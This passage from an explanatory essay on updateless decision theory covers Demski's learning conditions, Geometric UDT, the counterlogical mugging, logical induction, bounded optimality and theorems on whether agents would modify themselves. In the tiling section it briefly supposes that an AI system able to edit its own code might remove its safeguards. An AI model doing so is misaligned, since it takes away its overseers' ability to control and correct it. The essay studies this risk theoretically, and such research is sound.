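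Another reader suggested that worlds that reward an act might cancel out worlds that punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he doubts that everything cancels. He now claims only that an agent with a broad prior will often be influenced more by worlds she isn't in than by what she knows about her own, unless someone designed the prior to prevent this. A third reader thought limited computing power would solve the problem, since an agent short of time should consider more likely worlds first and might then never consider the lizards. But that agent would do better because she fell short of the ideal rule, so her success is hardly a reason to aim at it.

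### Two conditions for learning

Demski defines two conditions that an agent might meet if she is to learn. Let P₀ be her prior, and let Pₙ be what it would become if she updated on everything she observes in her first *n* weeks.

*Learning-UDT*: for every *n*, there is a time after which all her decisions are the best ones by Pₙ.

*Eventual Learning*: in week *t*, she makes the updateless choice using P_f(t) as her prior, where *f*(*t*) never decreases and grows without limit.

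Learning-UDT covers *n* = 0, so she must eventually choose by her original prior as well as by every updated version of it, which is possible only if they all come to support the same choices. Eventual Learning lets her abandon the original prior. If *f*(*t*) = *t*, she is fully updateful, but Demski intends *f*(*t*) to lag behind *t*. With a year's delay, for example, she might use only what she had learned by the same week of the previous year.

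With this delay, an agent in the repeated mugging pays $5,200 over 52 weeks. She stops in week 53, when she starts to consider how the coin fell. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, she never stops, because the latest toss is always too recent for her to consider.

In the repeated mugging, Learning-UDT requires something the agent cannot do. She should pay every week by P₀ but refuse every week by P₁, so however long she waits, she can't do what is best by both. The condition therefore rules out any prior that would put her in this position. It would permit a prior on which Omega gives up after ten years, since the same choices would be best by both P₀ and P₁ from then on.

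The next table compares the two conditions with ordinary UDT when the agent loses the coin flip. In the last row, the lizards pay $20,000 for each week in which she would refuse on Earth.

| Omega's game | Ordinary UDT | Eventual Learning with a year's delay | Learning-UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss, reused every week | Pays forever | Pays for 52 weeks, then refuses | Impossible to satisfy |
| A new toss every week | Pays every time | Pays every time | Satisfied by paying |
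| A new toss every week, and a 50% prior for Lizard World | Refuses every time | Refuses for 52 weeks, then pays | Impossible to satisfy |

Ruth wrote her list after decades on Earth, so lizards had no influence on it. If she rewrites it every New Year using what she has learned, she is doing something close to Eventual Learning.

Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can amount to a refusal to learn, but he doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it. He leaves open whether there is a prior that is rich enough to learn from and would also lead an ordinary updateless agent to satisfy his conditions.

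### The defender's reply

In the essay, Demski debates an imaginary defender of UDT, who points out that an updateless agent passes up the best act in her actual situation only when her prior gives her a good reason, namely a larger expected gain elsewhere. The agent who pays Omega every week has such a reason, but Eventual Learning would require her to ignore it after a while, just because it is old.

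The defender adds that any updating gives an agent a motive to modify herself. Suppose Omega's visits will last for fifty years, or 2,600 weeks. Before the toss, and ignoring any discount for later weeks, paying every week is worth 2,600 × $4,950 = $12,870,000. Paying for only the first year is worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400. Before the toss, an agent who expects to stop after a year would therefore pay up to $12.6 million to be altered so that she never stops. A way of deciding seems defective if its users would pay so much to be rid of it. An agent with a suitably restricted prior would have no such motive, but the defender calls this restriction delusional unless reality rules out games like Omega's.

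Demski grants that reality doesn't rule them out. On self-modification, he notes that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unaltered. (Demski and colleagues sketched some results of this kind the following year.) He suspects that an agent with a broad prior would modify herself anyway, out of ignorance. He reasons that she could see, as he does, that UDT has trouble learning.

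His main answer is that a reason supplied by the prior may not be a good one. The defender is right about invented decision problems, where the prior is correct by stipulation. But an agent that starts with rough guesses about a vast range of worlds has no assurance that its prior is correct.

The defender replies that Alice must trust her prior, since it is the most accurate description of the world she can give. He cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein, which suggests that an agent who rates possible beliefs by how well she would do by acting on them will rate her own highest. Demski says this holds only for beliefs she can write down in full. Alice can consistently think that Bob's beliefs, or her own future beliefs, are more accurate than her current ones, as long as she doesn't know exactly what they are. The defender objects that she can then treat Bob's beliefs as information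 and respond to them when she learns them, without changing her prior. But to plan for this, she would need a prior large enough to contain every set of beliefs Bob might have, and those could be as complicated as the prior itself.

That reply makes updating look like a shortcut for bounded agents and leaves UDT as the ideal. Demski wants a stronger conclusion, so he imagines people who know exactly what a superintelligent machine should value and can make it follow UDT perfectly. They only have to choose its prior, and the defender says they should give it their own. A broader prior would lead it to make sacrifices for worlds they don't believe in, and a better-informed one might lead it to refuse bargains they would want it to accept.

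However, people can't write down their own priors. Suppose they have narrowed theirs down to two candidates, and only the machine can find out which is correct. If the machine gives each candidate a weight of one half forever, it might do something catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. The defender agrees that the machine should find out which candidate is correct and update on the answer. Demski says that people are also still working out which prior they endorse, so they shouldn't be updateless about that either.

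This is a good reason for Colin not to tie himself forever to the probabilities he has today. It isn't a reason to stop paying Omega, because he may be quite sure that even odds were right for the coin. Demski thinks some condition determines when an agent should update, but he admits he hasn't found it.

### Learning against firmness

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) doubts that there is a neat condition to find. He argues that every piece of information presents a trade-off. An agent who lets her choice depend on it can respond better to her circumstances, but she gives other people a way to influence her. Alice faced this trade-off in Chicken, where she could prevent crashes by swerving whenever her opponent dared, but doing so would encourage him to dare.

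Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents need not fear information. He described learning as responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so an agent can look at anything and still do what she would have committed to. Soto agreed that she can look, but argued that before relying on anything she sees, she must decide which of her actions should depend on it. Learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use doesn't avoid the problem. If that choice depends on what she has learned, other people can influence it, and if it doesn't, she was already updateless.

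Soto concludes that there is no "universal (belief-independent) rule" for deciding what to update on. With the payoffs used earlier for Chicken, Alice should respond to her opponent's move if she initially thinks the chance that he is crazy is above 1/10, and ignore it if she thinks the chance is lower. A rule that disregarded her prior would be wrong in one of these cases. And if two drivers each think the other will almost certainly give way, they may both commit to daring. If they do, they crash and get −10 each, although each chose the best policy by her own prior.

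Soto also compares updateless agents to gamblers who always make the bet with the highest expected value. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any part of her money on a 60% chance of doubling it. She maximises her expected wealth by betting everything each time, but after ten rounds she has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left. Updateful agents might similarly survive longer than agents who stake everything on their priors. But updateful agents might also lose most of what they have to people who exploit them, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

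One of Soto's readers proposed that agents should update on what they calculate but not on what they observe. Such an agent would pay Omega when a coin flip goes against her but not when a digit of π does, and she would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation is blurred, and that others might exploit agents who update on their calculations. The proposal also does not solve the problem of the lizards, because the agent knows by observation that she lives on Earth and so would not update on it.

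A December 2025 review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* defends a more developed position of this type. The reviewer accepts that nobody can both stick entirely to a prior and learn, and proposes that agents rely on their priors about physics but learn about logic. The reviewer expects the formal version of this view to imply something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't yet proved it.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

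Demski also considers a compromise in which the agent pays Omega only some of the time. If Omega will visit five times and the agent has $500, the agent could treat the two ways the coin might fall as parties to a negotiation and choose the number of payments that maximises the product of the parties' final wealth. This is a version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the benefits of an agreement.

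| Payments | Wealth if the coin falls for her | Wealth if it falls against her | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice, whereas an agent who maximised expected wealth would pay all five times. The calculation assumes that both parties would have nothing if they failed to agree. If they could keep the $500 they started with, the losing party would reject even one payment. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy and admits that the losing party gains nothing from the deal.

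He turned the idea into a definite proposal a year later, in *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025). The proposal builds on his answer to a reader who didn't see why choosing between two candidate priors called for any updating. The reader imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation that reveals which is which. An updateless agent does the calculation and opens the right envelope, because by her prior that policy is worth $100, while opening one at random is worth −$4,950. She therefore seems to learn from the calculation without updating.

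Demski agrees about the envelopes but thinks other cases are harder. Suppose a machine's prior gives equal probability to humans valuing rainbows and to humans valuing puppies, and the machine will learn which is true within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual universe matters, making whatever humans turn out to value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, and always making rainbows is worth 50. But people who value rainbows might care just as much about rainbows in the possible world where humans value puppies, and people who value puppies might care about both worlds too. Such values, which Demski calls "nosy neighbors", change the calculation.

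| The machine's policy | Worth if humans value rainbows | Worth if humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless machine now makes rainbows even when it has overwhelming evidence that humans value puppies.

Under Geometric UDT, the machine first works out how well each hypothesis would fare under an updateful policy, which serves as the fallback. It then looks for the policy that maximises the product of the gains over that fallback:

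π\* = argmax over π of Πᵢ [Eᵢ(u | π) − Eᵢ(u | fallback)]

Here Πᵢ multiplies together the gains for all the hypotheses, and Eᵢ is the expected value if hypothesis *i* is true. The rule has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis below its fallback value, because two losses would multiply to give a positive number. In the example, the fallback values are 100 and 90, and neither expected value can be raised above its fallback without lowering the other. The machine therefore makes what humans turn out to value. If it could make rainbows more easily in the puppy world and puppies more easily in the rainbow world, an exchange could raise both expected values.

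One critic thought the machine should make rainbows everywhere, because they are easier to make and, if both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world is actual. Demski replied that this would be correct if the even odds described what people want. But he had in mind people who don't know their true values, and he argued that Geometric UDT does better by those values, whatever they turn out to be. That claim is too strong, because people who value rainbows get 100 from his proposal and 200 from ordinary UDT. His proposal does guarantee people at least 90, whereas ordinary UDT could leave them with nothing.

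Demski acknowledges a more serious limitation, which arises when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Anything good by one is bad by the other, so they can never both gain. The product then can't rise above zero, and the machine has no reason to prefer even a change that would help all the other hypotheses. If the range is so broad that every hypothesis has an opposite, no policy improves on the fallback for all of them, and the fallback is just to be updateful. Demski suggests that the machine might bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values, but he hasn't worked out how to choose one.

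The result also depends on how someone divides the prior into hypotheses. If the two ways Omega's coin can fall count as separate hypotheses, paying leaves one of them $100 below its fallback, so the agent refuses even in the original one-shot game. If a single hypothesis covers the whole game, paying gains $4,950 over the fallback, and she pays. But if Lizard World counts as another hypothesis, she still refuses, because the fallback is an updateful policy, which the lizards reward, and paying Omega on Earth would leave the Lizard World hypothesis worse off. She would at least be safe from lizards who wanted her to hop, because hopping would leave the Earth hypothesis below its fallback. To use Geometric UDT, Colin would have to decide beforehand which of his uncertainties to treat as separate parties, which raises much the same difficulty as deciding what to update on.

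## The cost of computing what the rule says

Suppose Colin has a prior he is happy with and has decided which of his uncertainties to treat as separate parties. He still has to find the policy that is best according to that prior. No person or computer can do this by checking every policy, except in the smallest problems.

### Counting the policies

An agent that can respond to each of *O* possible observations with any of *A* actions has Aᴼ policies. With 2 actions and 20 possible observations, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, which a computer can check quickly. With 2 actions and ten bits of observation (the answers to ten yes-or-no questions), there are 1,024 possible observations and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. A computer that had checked a trillion policies a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁰ of them.

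The number of policies grows even faster when an agent acts repeatedly, because her response at each step can depend on everything she has seen so far. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the number at about A^(Oⁿ) for *n* steps, where *O* is now the number of possible observations at each step. If *A* and *O* are both 2, each extra step roughly squares the number of policies.

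The post also explains why no search method will help in general. For any policy, there is a possible environment that rewards an agent for having exactly that policy and punishes her for any deviation, even in situations she never meets. Searching for the best policy in such an environment is like trying combinations on a lock, because each failure rules out only one.

Most of Colin's problems are easier than this. What he eats in restaurants hardly affects how blackmailers treat him, so he can decide the two separately. If all 20 responses in the small example were independent in this way, he would have to evaluate only 2 × 20 = 40 options instead of a million policies. But he has to know that they are independent, and a predictor can link any two of his choices by making the reward for one depend on the other.

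Colin could ignore such links and choose one action at a time, as UDT 1.0 does. He would then compare two actions whenever something happened, but he might end up like the button-presser who collects $5 when she could have had $10. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* favours roughly this kind of method, which improves a policy until no small change helps. The hope is that the resulting policy will usually be good enough in environments less perverse than the lock.

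### Trusting a calculation before doing it

If Colin works out his responses as situations arise, he doesn't know today what he will do tomorrow. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff required theories of self-trust to account for this uncertainty, and called the requirement the Vingean Principle. As Demski and colleagues restate it, such a theory must allow for an agent who can't predict what her later self will choose. She has to base her trust on general properties of how her later self decides. People trust chess computers in this way, since someone who could predict a computer's every move wouldn't need it.

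Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify herself, provided the environment is fair. They find the result unsatisfying because she makes all her choices in one calculation and so never has to trust a later one. Their theorem for UDT 1.0 is closer to what Colin needs. There, the agent knows that her later choices will come from the same rule, but not what they will be. Under several further assumptions, she still has no reason to modify herself.

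One of those assumptions is that she expects her later choice to be worth at least as much as the best choice actually is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. They also assume that there are no coordination problems like the one with the buttons, and that a self-modification can change the response to only one observation.

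An agent who may miscalculate can sometimes do better by committing to an act in advance than by working out the right one later. Suppose Colin will face one of two equally likely situations tomorrow. Paying is right in one and refusing is right in the other, and the right act is worth 10 to him and the wrong act nothing. If he binds himself tonight to pay, he can expect 5. If he waits, he chooses correctly with probability *r* but loses *c* to the effort of calculating, so he can expect 10*r* − *c*. With *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 1, that is 8, and he should wait and calculate. With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 2, it is 4, and he should bind himself to paying, even though that will be wrong half the time.

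### Calculation as a kind of learning

Standard decision theory rules out mistakes of this kind because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what she knows. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an article by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates the standard view with Alexei, who is playing a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game would respond to his button presses.

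The statistician Leonard Savage remarked in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Lipman (1991) quotes this remark in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* and treats such a person as uncertain between several states of the world, some of which are logically impossible. As she calculates, she eliminates the states she discovers are inconsistent.

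On this account, calculation changes an agent's beliefs much as observation does. That creates a problem for an updateless agent. If Colin works out a digit of π, should he choose by the probabilities he had before the calculation or by those he has afterwards? He can't ignore everything he has calculated, because he uses arithmetic to compare his policies, so he has to decide which logical facts to ignore.

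### The counterlogical mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin in his original game with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. Omega tells you that the digit is 8 and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid in the even case. People now call this test case the counterlogical mugging.

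Let *p* be the probability Colin gives to the digit's being even. The policy of paying is then worth

(1 − *p*) × $10,000 − *p* × $100 = $10,000 − $10,100*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 100/101, or about 99%. Before he has looked into the question, *p* is 1/2 and paying is worth $4,950. If he half remembers the digit and is 95% sure that it is even, paying is still worth $405. Once he has checked the calculation and is certain, it is worth −$100. The answer depends on which stage of his thinking he chooses by.

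*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, another LessWrong post, gives an argument for choosing by the earliest stage. Suppose an artificial agent has to write a program to play Omega's game on its behalf. The agent can't yet calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Choosing whether the program should pay amounts to choosing whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the agent considers the two equally likely, it should accept, so it should write a program that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. If the agent would decide differently when playing the game itself, it has a reason to replace itself with that program. The post suggests that a consistent agent may therefore have to keep a "logical prior" forever and continue making sacrifices for worlds it knows are impossible.

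However, it isn't clear what Omega is supposed to predict. When a coin lands heads, there is an ordinary answer to what you would have done if it had landed tails. But if the digit is odd and you always check such claims, it is hard to say what you would have done if the digit had been even and you had checked. Nesov answers that Omega can copy your program, replace the part that calculates the digit with the wrong answer, and run the edited copy. One reader objected that the result then depends on how Omega edits the program. Another wondered whether you should also pay if Omega's game depended on whether zero is even. This problem doesn't arise if Omega only works out what you would do if someone *told* you the digit was even, because then it only has to run you on that input.

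*Doubts about Updatelessness* develops the objection to editing. A capable reasoner might calculate the digit by many methods, some of them hard to recognise as calculations of π. To deceive such a reasoner consistently, Omega would have to falsify everything connected with the digit, and eventually all of mathematics. If Omega changes only the obvious calculations, it will treat two agents differently because one calculates in an unusual way, even though both would always act the same way in reality. The author therefore considers the problem unfair. This is a good objection to Nesov's version of the game, but it doesn't affect the argument about the successor program if Omega only has to work out what the program would do when told that the digit is even.

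### Which facts to ignore

Demski and colleagues suggest that an agent should ignore a fact only when the predictor also ignores it. They return to the ordinary counterfactual mugging, with stakes of $10 and $100, but give Omega a biased coin. You initially consider every bias equally likely, and Omega shows you some practice tosses before the one that decides the outcome.

Suppose you see twenty practice tosses, all heads, so you should give heads a probability of 21/22. In one version of the game, Omega asks what you would have done after those same twenty tosses if the final toss had gone the other way. Paying is worth 100 − 110 × 21/22 = −$5, so even an updateless agent refuses. In the other version, Omega rewards you according to how likely you were to pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen. Heads and tails are equally likely on average across the possible biases, so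 always paying is worth $45, and an updateless agent ignores the twenty heads and pays.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a general argument for the same conclusion. If a predictor holds some piece of information fixed, an agent can never do worse in expectation by looking at it before she chooses her policy, since she can still choose the policy she would have chosen without it. Colin should therefore use as much mathematics as he can, except the facts that the predictor imagines being otherwise. This advice is useful if he knows how the predictor works. If he doesn't, he has to guess, and he has to calculate to make that guess.

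Ignoring more of what it knows also makes it harder for an agent to choose well. Nesov points out that an agent who knows too little can't compute the best policy, or even write it down. Colin can't disregard the 10,000th digit of π without also disregarding the formulas that would let him quickly recover it. If he went back to the beliefs he had before he learned to multiply, he couldn't work out what paying Omega was worth.

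Cole Wyeth raises a related worry in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. An agent who keeps to her early beliefs about mathematics "may follow a stupid strategy forever" just because those beliefs were wrong. Wyeth thinks updateless decision theory is a response to limited computation. An agent who could think through every possible commitment at the moment she came into existence could make all the valuable ones then. A limited agent makes them retroactively because she realises only later which ones are valuable.

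Wyeth instead proposes an agent who uses everything she now knows, including her mathematics, to choose commitments for the future. She starts as an evidential decision theorist and rewrites herself when she sees reason to. She would pay Omega in games she had anticipated, but not in one she first heard about after losing. This doesn't entirely remove the danger, because she might rewrite herself in her first moments, when she knows almost nothing.

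### Choosing a policy early and thinking later

An agent can also lose by thinking too much. In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has less computing power than the agent. It knows how she makes decisions, but she can calculate its forecast. If she does so before deciding, she treats the forecast as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the large box empty. An agent who had committed to the large box alone before calculating the forecast would have found $1,000,000 in it.

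A reply to the LessWrong question *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* argues from this that an agent should still think for as long as she can, but should decide early how she will use her later conclusions. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, she might first resolve to do whatever she predicts the other player will do, and then start predicting. She has to think long enough to find this strategy, but commit to it before she knows what the other player will do.

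To choose early, she needs reasonable beliefs about things she hasn't calculated. In 2016, Garrabrant and several colleagues proposed a method for forming them, called logical induction. It resembles a market in shares that pay $1 if a mathematical statement turns out to be true, where the price of a share is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A traditional Bayesian must have probabilities that no bookmaker could exploit for a certain profit. Demski and colleagues explain that this standard is too strict here, because a bookmaker who can calculate further than she can will take her money. Logical induction requires only that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

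A reasoner who meets this condition eventually assigns a probability of about one half to a remote digit of π being even, provided no efficient method can predict such digits. In the long run, she also learns many mathematical patterns before she can prove them. But the condition doesn't say how soon this will happen. Her early probabilities "can be almost anything", as Demski and colleagues put it, yet a strictly updateless agent would have to rely on them. Demski and colleagues also find that an updateless agent lacks the capacity to treat her whole state of belief as an observation, because she would need probabilities for statements that list all her other probabilities. Those statements are much longer than any she has yet considered.

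In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) had already proposed a way around the bad early beliefs. An agent with time for *n* steps of logical induction chooses a policy using her beliefs after a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*). The policy is a program that takes her final beliefs as input and outputs an action. If *n* is a million and *f*(*n*) is the logarithm of *n* to base 2, she chooses her policy after about 20 steps and uses the remaining steps to gather information for it.

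With a suitable *f*, such an agent eventually learns to pay in the counterlogical mugging if the digit is too hard to calculate in *f*(*n*) steps. She also learns to take only the large box in Agent Simulates Predictor if she chooses her policy early enough for the predictor to follow her reasoning. Both results concern the long run and depend on the choice of *f*. An agent who stops earlier pays in more versions of the mugging but takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to choose *f*.

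One reader suggested letting an even earlier stage decide how to use the early stage. Soto replied that this adds protection against learning too much but gives more power to a stage with too little information, so it doesn't remove the trade-off he sees in every choice of what to update on.

Demski also describes a problem called Troll Bridge that the method probably fails. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 5 for staying where she is and 0 if the bridge explodes. She occasionally acts at random to learn about options she would otherwise never try, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when she crosses at random. She should cross on purpose. But if she had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, she would cross only at random, so crossing would lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, an agent who can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can prove the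 statement itself. She therefore concludes that crossing leads to an explosion, and stays where she is. Stopping earlier only delays this conclusion. Demski gave this as a sketch he hadn't checked in detail, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano doubted that the proof works.

### Deciding how long to deliberate

Demski's agent needs someone to choose *f* for her, but Colin has no one to do that for him. If he tries to work out how long to think about a blackmailer, that takes time too, and he might wonder how much time to spend on it. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes this as a regress of higher-order decision problems, which arises whenever one tries to include an agent's limits in an account of rational choice. Mongin discusses the same regress in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, as part of a challenge to the common assumption that optimising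 makes an agent rational.

Lipman asks whether the regress makes it incoherent to describe a limited agent as optimising. He starts with an agent's possible actions and adds every procedure by which she could learn more about them. She may be unsure how well those procedures work, so he adds every procedure for choosing among procedures, and so on. The finite levels generally leave out some options, such as a procedure that uses a calculation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end. Lipman proves that if the construction continues beyond the finite levels, it eventually stops growing, provided there is some limit (which may be infinite) on how much a single calculation can reveal. The resulting set contains every way the agent could reduce her uncertainty, and the model represents her uncertainty about every option in it. Lipman then assumes that she takes the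 option that seems best to her.

The theorem answers an objection to economists' models but doesn't give Colin a method. The theorist, not the agent, goes through the infinite sequence, and the option that seems best to the agent may be a terrible one. If Colin's first impression is that he has thought enough, Lipman's model represents him as stopping.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald offered more practical advice around 1990. They proposed treating a calculation as an act whose value depends on whether it improves a later choice:

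value of a calculation = expected value of the act chosen after it − expected value of the act preferred now − cost of the calculation

Lipman has an example that fits this formula. You can have $100 or an envelope, and the envelope is empty if a certain 500-digit number is prime and contains $200 otherwise. If you think the number is equally likely to be prime or not, either choice is worth $100 on average. If you find out whether it is prime before choosing, you will get $200 half the time and $100 half the time, an average of $150. The calculation is therefore worth doing if it costs less than $50.

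To avoid the regress, Russell and Wefald have the agent estimate these values quickly instead of calculating them exactly. Their simplest estimate values each calculation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards, which can make her stop too soon. Suppose the envelope contains $200 if two remote digits of π are both odd or both even, and nothing otherwise. Finding one digit doesn't change the odds, so by this estimate each calculation is worthless. Finding both is worth $50. If each calculation costs $10, she should do both for a net gain of $30, but an agent using this estimate does neither.

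### The best program for a machine

Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) approach the problem differently in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Instead of asking which act is best, or how long an agent should think about it, they ask which program would give the best results on the machine the agent has. A program *l* is bounded optimal if

*l* = argmax over *l*′ in L_M of V(*l*′, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the range of environments it may face, and V is the expected value of running a program on M in those environments. A program that computes for too long or too short a time gets bad results, so comparing programs by V accounts for computation time without a separate rule.

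Suppose a machine has one second to answer each question. A list of stored answers is right 80% of the time, and a rough calculation is right 90% of the time. An exact calculation would always be right, but it takes ten seconds and so never finishes. The rough calculation is therefore best. On a machine ten times as fast, the exact calculation is best, and on one too slow to finish either calculation in time, the list is best. Whether an agent should commit to a list of answers or to a procedure for calculating them can therefore depend on her hardware.

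An agent with a bounded-optimal program might also pay Omega. If the environments include predictors that read programs, and the designer compares programs before the coin toss, a program that pays earns more on average than one that refuses. The agent doesn't need to work out what it would have committed to.

However, finding the best program can be harder than finding the best act in any one case. Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal programs only for restricted kinds of agent. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on sufficiently hard problems, it would do at least as well as any rival when run on a machine faster than the rival's by some fixed factor. This standard is easier to meet, but the factor could be large. Both standards also depend on the designer's beliefs about the environment, so a designer who gave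 Lizard World a high probability could choose a program that behaved absurdly on Earth.

An agent might instead learn from experience which methods work. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer consider an agent who faces an endless series of decisions, including bets on digits of π and games against other agents. She has many hypotheses, each of which recommends acts and predicts the reward for following them. To count as rational, she must keep testing any efficiently computable hypothesis that continues to predict more reward than she expects to get, and may reject it only if the actual rewards fall short of its predictions. The paper shows that such an agent comes to value bets on unpredictable digits at their average payout without calculating the digits.

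This guarantee also applies only in the long run. An agent who gets one chance to cross a desert can't test hypotheses about drivers repeatedly. Learning from rewards also seems unlikely to make her pay in the counterfactual mugging, because each time Omega asks, she gets a better result by refusing. She would receive the compensating $100 on other occasions, when she had made no choice that the reward could reinforce.

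### What Colin has committed himself to

If Colin has committed to the ideal output, he is committed to something definite even when nobody can work out what it is. He may break this commitment without knowing it. A better calculation shows him what he was already committed to, but never releases him from it.

Colin might commit himself only to approximating the ideal output. Similarly, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) want to describe an ideal procedure suitable for artificial systems to approximate. Colin would need to say what counts as close. In the button game, the ideal policy is to press green on both turns. Pressing green once and red once matches it on one turn and earns nothing, whereas pressing red twice matches it on neither turn and earns $5. Closeness in value is a better measure, and he can sometimes work out the largest possible error without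 finding the ideal policy. Nobody can earn more than $10 in that game, so anyone who earns $5 has fallen short by at most $5. In a problem like the lock, though, a policy with one wrong response out of 1,024 could lose everything.

Or he might commit to a particular program that he can run, such as a set of questions he asks himself in order, with a time limit. He can then tell whether he has kept his commitment, and he can try the program out on invented cases before adopting it. The disadvantage is that if he discovers a mistake in the program, he should still follow it, unless he included instructions for revising it. Under either of the other commitments, he should correct the mistake and act on the better answer.

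## Agents who follow the rule imperfectly

Colin may know what his rule requires and still not do it. He might decide the rule is bad and change how he makes decisions, or he might intend to follow it but fail. An ideal agent never fails in this second way, so the only question for her is whether she would want to keep the rule.

### Whether an ideal agent would keep the rule

Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They worry that an AI system able to edit its own code might remove its safeguards. Causal decision theory doesn't tile, because someone who follows it and hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor makes a forecast would want to become a person who takes only the large box.

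Suppose Colin can swallow a pill tonight that will make him refuse a blackmailer tomorrow. In the paper's model, every self-modifying action like this has a double, such as pretending to swallow the pill, which looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. Any policy π that includes self-modifications therefore has an "effective" version, eff(π), with the same outward behaviour. If Colin swallows the pill under π, then under eff(π) he pretends to swallow it and still refuses the blackmailer tomorrow.

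The fairness assumption is that policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. Since eff(π) contains no self-modifications, it is its own effective version, and so

Eₚ(u | π\* = π) = Eₚ(u | π\* = eff(π)).

Colin can do as well with some policy that excludes the pill as with any policy that includes it. UDT 1.1 compares all policies at once, so it never ranks a policy with a self-modification strictly above every policy without one. This proof doesn't rule out that Colin is indifferent and swallows the pill anyway.

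Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying" because the agent never has to trust a later choice. Their second theorem concerns UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time. It also assumes coordination, meaning that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's actions, judged singly, is at least as good as the action she actually takes. Suppose she strictly prefers swallowing the pill to pretending to swallow it. Fairness implies that the effective version of her policy is just as good as the policy itself. Coordination then implies that pretending is at least as good as swallowing, which contradicts the supposition.

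The coordination assumption excludes cases like the button game, where an agent can end up pressing red twice only because she expects to. Demski and colleagues criticize this theorem about as harshly as the first. They write that the agent trusts herself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

In the third theorem, the agent reasons about how her later self will choose without having to predict the choice, as the Vingean Principle requires. Each self-modification fixes her response to one other observation, and that response can't be a further self-modification. For the pill, the proof goes as follows.

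1. By a finer-grained fairness assumption, swallowing the pill is worth exactly as much as pretending to swallow it and refusing tomorrow anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an act tonight, without self-modification, and a response tomorrow.
3. She expects to do at least as well as that if she acts well tonight and tomorrow's response is whatever a search for the best combination would output.
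4. The response that looks best on its own is the same as the one in the best combination.
5. She is certain that she will choose the response that looks best on its own, so she can expect as much without the pill as with it.

Steps 3 to 5 each rest on a separate assumption. The paper also concedes that the agent needs probabilities about her own probabilities, and that the known framework for handling these consistently is not computationally feasible. The restriction on self-modifications is also severe. The paper suggests that it could be loosened but not dropped, because an agent who learns from experience never observes all the results of a permanent change to herself.

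An appendix proves a variant with a shorter chain of steps and a slightly stronger conclusion, that swallowing the pill is worth no more than pretending to. The variant requires a stricter assumption about coordination, that learning how the agent responds to one observation never changes her best response to another. In the button game, an agent who expects to press green on the other turn presses green, as she should, and the third theorem's assumption about coordination holds. But she would switch to red if she learned that she would press red on the other turn. This violates the stricter assumption, so the variant doesn't apply to her. Demski and colleagues prefer the third theorem. They conjecture that a similar result holds for agents with limited computing power, given extra conditions on the agents' beliefs about statements too large for them to have considered yet, but they haven't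 proved it.

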